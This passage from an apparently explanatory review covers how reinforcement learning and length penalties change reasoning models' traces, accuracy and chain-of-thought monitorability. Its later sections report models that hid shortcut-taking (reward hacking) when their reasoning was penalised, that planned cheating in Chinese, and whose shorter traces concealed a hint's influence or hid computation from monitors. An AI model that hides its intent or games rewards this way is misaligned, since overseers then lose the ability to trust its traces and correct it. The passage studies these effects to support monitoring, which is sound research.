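Token replacement can let the trained model do some of the mathematics itself. In a response of 6,217 tokens, 4% is about 250 tokens, which is longer than many complete solutions to grade-school problems. The trained model can supply any word or number, and Zhang and colleagues report that it sometimes corrected the mathematics by replacing a number that violated a condition stated earlier in the problem.

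The best control for this used the starting model's own top token at disagreements. It opened with the same word and departed from random sampling under the same rule, but none of the later tokens came from the trained model. It recovered 51% of the gain, compared with 90.5% when the trained model supplied those tokens, so about 40% of the gain depended on the trained model's tokens after the opening. Zhang and colleagues also tried random tokens from the starting model's list of candidates on a few very hard problems. This produced no correct answers in 480 attempts, against three with the trained model's tokens, which is too small a difference to be informative.

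Another result suggests that choosing the right token is harder than knowing where a choice matters. Zhang and colleagues used only the starting model's uncertainty to identify the positions where its predictions differed most from the trained model's. Simple measures of uncertainty reached an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.96. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen position of this kind scores higher than a randomly chosen other position, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The starting model's uncertainty already marks most of the important positions, which is some evidence against the idea that training mainly taught the model when to act.

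Venhoff and colleagues' method makes it much harder for the trained model to import knowledge. At each steered token, the trained model can only select one of at most 15 vectors, so it cannot pass on a particular number. Venhoff and colleagues also removed parts of the method in turn, using the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter reinforcement-trained pairs. The full method recovered about 77% of the gain on MATH-500 and GSM8K. Choosing the behavior at random lowered this to 20–28%, and random vectors of the same size made both hybrids worse than their starting models. Steering at random positions removed the whole gain for the smaller pair and left 28% for the larger one.

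These controls show that the hybrid needs a suitable behavior in a suitable place, but not that the behaviors came entirely from the starting model, because the vectors were learned from the trained model's own tokens. A disagreement between the two models can also carry information about the problem. If the starting model is about to write a wrong number and the trained model would write a different one, the method steers at that point and may keep the starting model from making the mistake. Venhoff and colleagues count this as knowing when to use a behavior, but it also involves recognizing that a step is wrong.

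Methods that do not use the trained model during the response avoid the problem, but they recover less of the gain. The opening word "Alright" recovered 35%. It came from the trained model's habits, but it can't contain a solution because it is the same for every problem. Zhang and colleagues also tried power sampling, which sharpens a model without training it by repeatedly rewriting parts of a response to favor whole responses to which the starting model assigns high probability. Power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain on MATH-500 for the three pairs and did not consistently improve results on the AIME.

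So the starting model could clearly produce a substantial part of the gain from training unaided, perhaps a third. The rest of the 90.5% might come from timing that has to respond to each problem, or from knowledge. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it would help separate these to keep only the replacements that start a check, at the points the trained model chooses, and compare the results with those of a rule that inserts checks equally often. They did not run this test.

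### A direction measured before training

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, studied a different skill without importing anything from the trained model. They examined whether a model follows information in its prompt when that information contradicts what the model has memorized. For example, if a passage says that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, the model should answer from the passage. The responses are short phrases, so the results may not carry over to long reasoning.

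Gupta and Gupta trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, in nine ways. They then tested it on 1,089 facts that it knew, each contradicted by its prompt. Among answers that clearly followed either the prompt or memory, these shares followed the prompt:

| Training | Followed the prompt |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.8% |
| GRPO, five versions | 56.3% to 59.5% |
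| SFT without contradictions | 58.3% |
| SFT mostly on contradictions | 62.0% |
| DPO | 64.6% |

On a test like its own training data, the DPO model's share rose much further, from 58.6% to 96.4%. The nine versions also differed in their data and amount of training, so this result doesn't show that DPO is the best method for the skill. Four of the five GRPO versions had no reward for following the prompt over memory, but they did improve at what they were rewarded for. One version's score for ordinary question answering rose from 44.2% to 56.3%.

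Gupta and Gupta then disabled attention heads one at a time to find the eight that mattered most for this task. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text. In each of the six trained versions they checked, at least seven of the eight were the same as in the starting model. None of the eight were among the most important heads for a task that required recalling facts from memory, so they were not just heads that matter for every task.

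Gupta and Gupta also calculated a direction before any training began. They took the starting model's average activations when it followed the prompt and subtracted its average activations when it followed memory. On 137 facts from the second test, adding this direction to the starting model raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 46.7% to 56.9%. The DPO model reached 75.9% on the same facts, so the direction recovered 35% of the gain. Adding more of the direction recovered 40% but disturbed the model's other predictions more than their limit allowed.

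The direction was calculated before training, so it can't contain anything learned in training. This result is therefore stronger evidence of an existing ability than either hybrid provides. The remaining 65% could come from using the same parts of the model more precisely or from something new that the method can't detect.

The results of the reverse experiment are less clear. With the direction subtracted, the DPO model followed the prompt in 42.5% of its answers, compared with 70.1% with a random direction subtracted. For the SFT model trained on contradictions, the figures were 26.7% and 67.2%. Gupta and Gupta take this as evidence that both gains depend on the original direction. But both models ended below the starting model's 46.7%, so the subtraction also damaged an ability the model had before training. The DPO model also gave more answers that did not clearly follow either source.

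### How far SFT and GRPO change token choices

Reinforcement learning may be easier to reproduce with a few borrowed decisions because it changes fewer decisions than SFT does. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared SFT and GRPO in *The Imitation Game*. Each trained model wrote responses using its most likely token at every step, and the researchers then checked how the starting model ranked that token at the same point.

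| Starting model's rank for the token | After SFT | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 78.9% | 95.1% |
| Second or third choice | 15.6% | 4.8% |
| Lower | 5.5% | 0.2% |

After GRPO, about 5% of tokens differed from the starting model's first choice, close to the 4% that the token-replacement hybrid borrowed. After SFT, about 20% did. The words most affected by SFT included terms from the wording of the tasks, such as "requested", "allowed" and "grid", while those most affected by GRPO were more often words such as "count", "sum" and "determined". *The Imitation Game* interprets this as SFT teaching the model the style of its examples and GRPO adjusting its reasoning, but word lists are weak evidence for that.

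Some difference is expected because GRPO trains on the model's own attempts, which already consist mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability. The two runs also used different data, and SFT's learning rate was five times as high as GRPO's. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the training method.

Changing a small share of tokens could also change the reasoning a lot. In a response of 1,000 tokens, 0.2% is two tokens, and either could change the rest of the solution. This measurement is made along the trained model's text, so it counts the two tokens but not how different the response would have been without them.

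### Looking for planted errors

If training improves a model's judgment of when to check, its internal signs of an error might become clearer. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, looked for this in OLMo-2-1B, a small instruction-trained model, at 13 points during reinforcement learning. They took the model's correct solutions to grade-school math problems, planted an arithmetic mistake in an early step, such as by adding 3 to a number, and had the model continue from there. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, to tell altered solutions from unaltered ones using the model's activations at a later step that depended on the mistake.

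The probe's AUROC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 throughout training, with no clear trend, and results for two other kinds of mistake were equally flat. A different probe could tell early versions of the model from late ones with an AUROC of 0.93 at the final answer, but did little better than chance at the reasoning steps. Bangera and Gupta conclude that reinforcement learning changed how the model produces its answer but not how it represents errors.

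That would fit the view that training makes better use of existing abilities. But a probe only shows that information is present, and the model could have learned to act on the same signal more often without making it clearer. There was also little improvement to explain, since pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3% and pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%, which is three more problems out of 128. The earliest version tested had already been through 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so the probes would have missed any earlier change.

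## What this means for reading a model's behaviour

Developers and safety researchers read traces to find out why a model did something. They also run monitors, usually other language models, that search traces and actions for signs of misconduct. Both uses depend on the trace containing the reasons behind the answer. Training that changes a trace's length may also change how many of those reasons it contains.

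### What a missing check can mean

Suppose a model used to add up the multiples of 3 and then recheck the sum twice, and after further training it writes only the addition. There are at least three possible explanations:

- The model did not need the checks, because it adds small numbers correctly nearly every time.
- The model still checks the sum, but does so in its internal computation without writing anything.
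- Training removed checks that used to catch errors.

The new trace looks the same in each case, and a right answer doesn't show which case applies, but an experiment might. A researcher could change the sum in the trace from 63 to 60 and let the model continue. If the model answers 63 without writing a correction, it must have worked out the sum again silently. If it answers 60, it is relying on what the trace contains. The researcher could then make the model write a check on many unaltered problems. If accuracy rises, the missing checks were useful. The tone of a trace is no better a guide than a right answer, since Kim and colleagues found that self-distillation can remove words such as "maybe" while making a model less accurate.

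Silent work has become a more plausible explanation for a short trace as models have improved. The UK AI Security Institute measured how hard a mathematics problem models can solve with no written working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes. A short trace from a recent model is therefore weaker evidence that the model did little reasoning.

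Length training is one of several causes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a trace when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. It also reports that reinforcement learning can give a model more control over what it writes in its trace. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that monitoring relies on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

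### Vestigial reasoning

Longer traces are also hard to interpret. GRPO rewards a successful response as a whole, so a habit can survive just because it tends to accompany success. Some researchers call the result vestigial reasoning, by analogy with body parts that have lost their function.

Suppose a model decides loan applications and is rewarded, without being told, for approving Canadian applicants. Early in training, a reasoning trace that mentions an applicant's nationality may make approval more likely, so training encourages such traces. It also encourages traces that discuss only income but happen to end in the rewarded decision. Later, the model learns to use nationality directly when it decides. The reward then no longer depends on what the model writes beforehand, so it creates no pressure to remove that text. When researchers built a task of this kind and made the trained model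 answer without a trace, it still made mostly the same decisions.

A reward for correct answers puts little direct pressure on text that is equally common in right and wrong responses, so harmless phrases can persist indefinitely. This is a problem for the view that reinforcement learning should eventually remove most text that doesn't help, at least on the tasks used in training. That view attributes the striking examples to unfamiliar tasks or to rewards that also judged the reasoning trace.

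A better reply is that loan decisions need very little reasoning. On harder tasks, the trace as a whole clearly matters, since accuracy fell when Koh and colleagues made models skip the thinking block. Parts of a useful trace can still be vestigial, such as the thinking that Dynamic Rollout Editing removed with little change in accuracy.

Researchers have mostly argued about these training pressures informally. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a formal framework for measuring them and working out which ones make a trait more common. Applied to rechecking, the framework might show whether the habit spreads because it helps or because it happens to occur in successful responses.

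By the same argument, training with a length penalty favours removing vestigial text, so more of what remains should be useful. Supporters of length penalties add that a shorter trace leaves less room for a hidden message, which a model could spread thinly over a long text.

Opponents of length penalties worry that they push the model to pack more reasoning into each token, perhaps in wording that people can't follow. They would also rather let a model ramble than train it to choose its words carefully, because it could use the same care to avoid suspicion. On an easy task, a penalty might also remove the entire reasoning trace, including text that no longer serves a purpose. Such text can indicate what the model used to consider, although it doesn't reliably show what the model considers now.

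### Right answers with weaker support

Text that doesn't change the answer may still contain the argument for it. In *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when a trace ends before that argument is complete. They audited ten methods that interrupt a model once it seems ready to answer, using five reasoning models and eight benchmarks. They stored one full trace for each question and cut it where each method would have stopped, so the text before the cut was identical to the original.

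For four of the models, another language model then scored how well the remaining reasoning supported the final answer, from 10 to 100. The table gives average scores for correct answers only. The method, DEER, tests short continuations at transitions in the reasoning to decide whether to stop.

| Benchmark | gpt-oss-20b, full trace | gpt-oss-20b, stopped early | Qwen3.5-9B, full trace | Qwen3.5-9B, stopped early |
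|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 85.2 | 66.3 | 92.2 | 87.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 88.4 | 82.8 | 93.8 | 86.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 89.4 | 79.1 | 93.1 | 85.6 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 88.8 | 79.0 | 93.7 | 66.7 |

Losses were most consistent on TruthfulQA, where every method lost at least 9.8 points on every model. The worst result came from TERMINATOR, which uses a trained module to choose the stopping point. It lowered Qwen3.5-4B's TruthfulQA score for correct answers by 73 points.

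The cut left the earlier text unchanged, so these losses come from the missing text. The model gave a right answer that the remaining trace did not justify. It may have remembered the answer, worked it out silently or guessed, which can succeed on the three of the table's four benchmarks that are multiple-choice. An accuracy score counts the answer as a success in each case, but a reader of the trace would learn much less about why the model chose it.

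Nguyen and colleagues point out that full traces can have the same faults. Among full traces that scored below 50, 36% lacked a sufficient derivation and 49% contradicted the final answer, and the mix was similar for DEER. These percentages don't justify their inference that much of the weak support comes from the models themselves and not from early stopping, because they describe the kinds of fault among low-scoring traces but not how many traces scored low.

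The audit also shows that text after answer emergence sometimes affects the answer. Once gpt-oss-20b had given a right answer at one stopping point, its answers at later points were wrong 0.8% of the time on the 2026 AIME and 13.3% of the time on GPQA Diamond. Some of these reversals are due to random sampling. In a separate test with repeated answers at randomly chosen points, accuracy fell between earlier and later points by an average of 1.2 percentage points more than sampling would explain. An observer can't assume a model won't change its answer just because it has written the right one.

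Nguyen and colleagues forced models to stop without training them to do so, so a trained model might behave differently. It could learn to give its justification earlier, or to stop only when the justification is complete. The judge assessed only whether the text supports the answer, so a trace can score well even if the model reached its answer in some other way.

### Testing models trained to be brief

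Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, tested the effect of training directly. ("CoT" stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.) They trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Think with reinforcement learning on 2,223 competition mathematics problems, using three kinds of length pressure:

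- ThinkPrune cuts off responses at a fixed cap and rewards only correct answers.
- L1 states a target length in the prompt and penalizes responses for missing it in either direction. Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested each L1 model with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens.
- A group length penalty rewards correct responses for being shorter than others to the same question.

This gave 15 versions to compare with the starting models. In the first set of tests, the models made decisions such as whether a patient has diabetes. Three other language models saw one decision and predicted what the model would decide in a similar case, both with and without its trace. The faithfulness score is:

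score = (accuracy with trace − accuracy without trace) / (1 − accuracy without trace)

If the predictions are right 70% of the time without the trace and 80% with it, the score is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 versions, but a much shorter trace did not always lower it:

| Starting model | Training | Reduction in trace length | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
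| Olmo-3-7B-Think | L1 | about 70% | 38.4% | about 21% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Group length penalty | 75% | 32.7% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | Group length penalty | 65% | 29.8% | 33.1% |

Most of the losses came from models becoming less consistent. If a model gives the same answer to a question only 60% of the time, no trace can help anyone predict its answer more than 60% of the time. Before training, Olmo answered yes for every patient whose glucose level was in the diabetic range and no for 99% of the others. After L1 training with the 1,000-token target, it answered yes in 91% of samples for diabetic levels, in about half for prediabetic levels and in a quarter for normal ones. Its traces still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor, but its decisions no longer followed glucose reliably.

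Lewis-Lim and colleagues conclude that the main problem was inconsistency rather than information missing from the traces. But the two may be connected, because the longer reasoning might have made the model settle borderline cases the same way each time. They also compared their trained models with the starting models, not with models trained the same way without length pressure, so some of the inconsistency could come from reinforcement learning on mathematics in general.

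The second set of tests measured whether a monitor could tell from the trace that something improper had influenced the answer. In one test, the model saw evidence of a user's opinions and might adjust its advice to suit them. The monitor did almost as well on every trained model as on the model it was trained from, even when traces were up to 70% shorter. Even the shortest traces still mentioned the user's politics, which takes only a sentence.

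In the other test, a medical question included a misleading hint, such as a claim that most colleagues favored a wrong answer. Lewis-Lim and colleagues used a score that rises when the monitor detects real influence from the hint and falls when it raises false alarms. For most trained models, the score fell by 0.1 or less. With L1's 512-token target, however, it fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, including a drop from 0.87 to 0.62 for Qwen3-4B.

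The short traces hid the hint's role in two ways. Among Qwen3-8B's responses that gave the hinted answer, the share in which the monitor judged that the model had ignored the hint rose from 6% to 40%. In one case, the hint favored the wrong drug for a patient with a dangerous reaction after surgery. The starting model gave the hint as its reason for choosing that drug, while the trained model gave clinical reasons for the same choice. Qwen3-4B more often still mentioned the hint but presented it as agreeing with a medical argument. In both cases, a reader might mistake the shorter trace for better reasoning.

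The losses were more closely related to how much training had shortened a model's traces than to the traces' final length. Olmo with the 512-token target wrote longer traces than Qwen3-8B trained with ThinkPrune, but the monitor's score was 0.49 for Olmo and 0.83 for Qwen. Some models write more than others, so a minimum trace length would be a poor safeguard.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues summarize earlier experiments, which also gave mixed results. MacDermott and colleagues (2025) found that a penalty on word count had no consistent effect on monitoring, though some models learned to plan their cheating in Chinese. Chinese is written without spaces between words, so a simple word count may have registered very few. Kaufmann and colleagues (2026) predicted that length penalties would make monitoring harder and confirmed this on toy tasks. The evidence suggests that moderate shortening often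 leaves signs of outside influence visible, while heavy shortening can hide them. These results don't establish what happens in long tasks where a model acts on its own.

### Penalties on what the model writes

Penalizing particular content in the trace carries a more direct risk than penalizing length, because a model can avoid the penalty by leaving that content out. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this happened by accident. A penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning the reward without properly doing the task) also applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

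*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details of the run from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the model's solutions, so the model had not stopped taking them. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that penalising the written reasoning caused the model's silence about shortcuts.

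The 61% measures how often certain words appeared, and it is larger than the change in openly discussed shortcuts. If the number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as their associated features did, the number the model didn't mention in its trace roughly quadrupled, while the number it did mention fell by only about 10%. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

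Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models penalized for discussing shortcuts learned to hide their intent and kept taking the shortcuts. A less obvious penalty can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with the original GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model. They learned to take shortcuts while writing traces about actually solving the problem. This may be because the penalty favors reasoning that resembles the starting model's, and the starting model would normally have tried to solve the problem.

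### What to report

A claim that training improved a model's reasoning should include three results for both the starting model and the trained one:

1. **Accuracy with ample tokens**, at a budget no smaller than the training cap.
2. **The share of attempts finished**, at every budget tested.
3. **Accuracy at matched length.** Researchers can measure this as Carlon and colleagues did, by making both models answer after the same number of reasoning tokens.

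Suppose training raises a model's score with 4,000 tokens from 40% to 56%, while the share of attempts that finish rises from 50% to 80% and accuracy with ample tokens stays at 70%. The gain then comes from finishing more often. If both models score 58% when forced to answer after 4,000 tokens, the starting model already had the answers and only needed to stop. If the starting model scores 45% and the trained one 58%, the trained model is reaching its answers sooner. If accuracy with ample tokens had also risen, from 70% to 78%, the model would have become more accurate too, and the shares of attempts finishing within the larger budget would show that it was ample.

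Token counts should include the visible answer, because reasoning can move there from the trace. A control run like Arora and Zanette's, without the length penalty, would show how much the penalty contributed to the results.

None of these figures shows whether a trace remains useful to a monitor. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) recommends that developers of the most advanced models consider how their decisions affect monitoring. For a model trained to be brief, developers could run the monitoring tests before and after training and report how consistently the model answers the same question. They would need to do this at the length setting people will use. With a 3,000-token target, Qwen3-4B was nearly as easy to monitor on the medical questions as before training, but the same trained model was much harder to monitor with a 512-token target.
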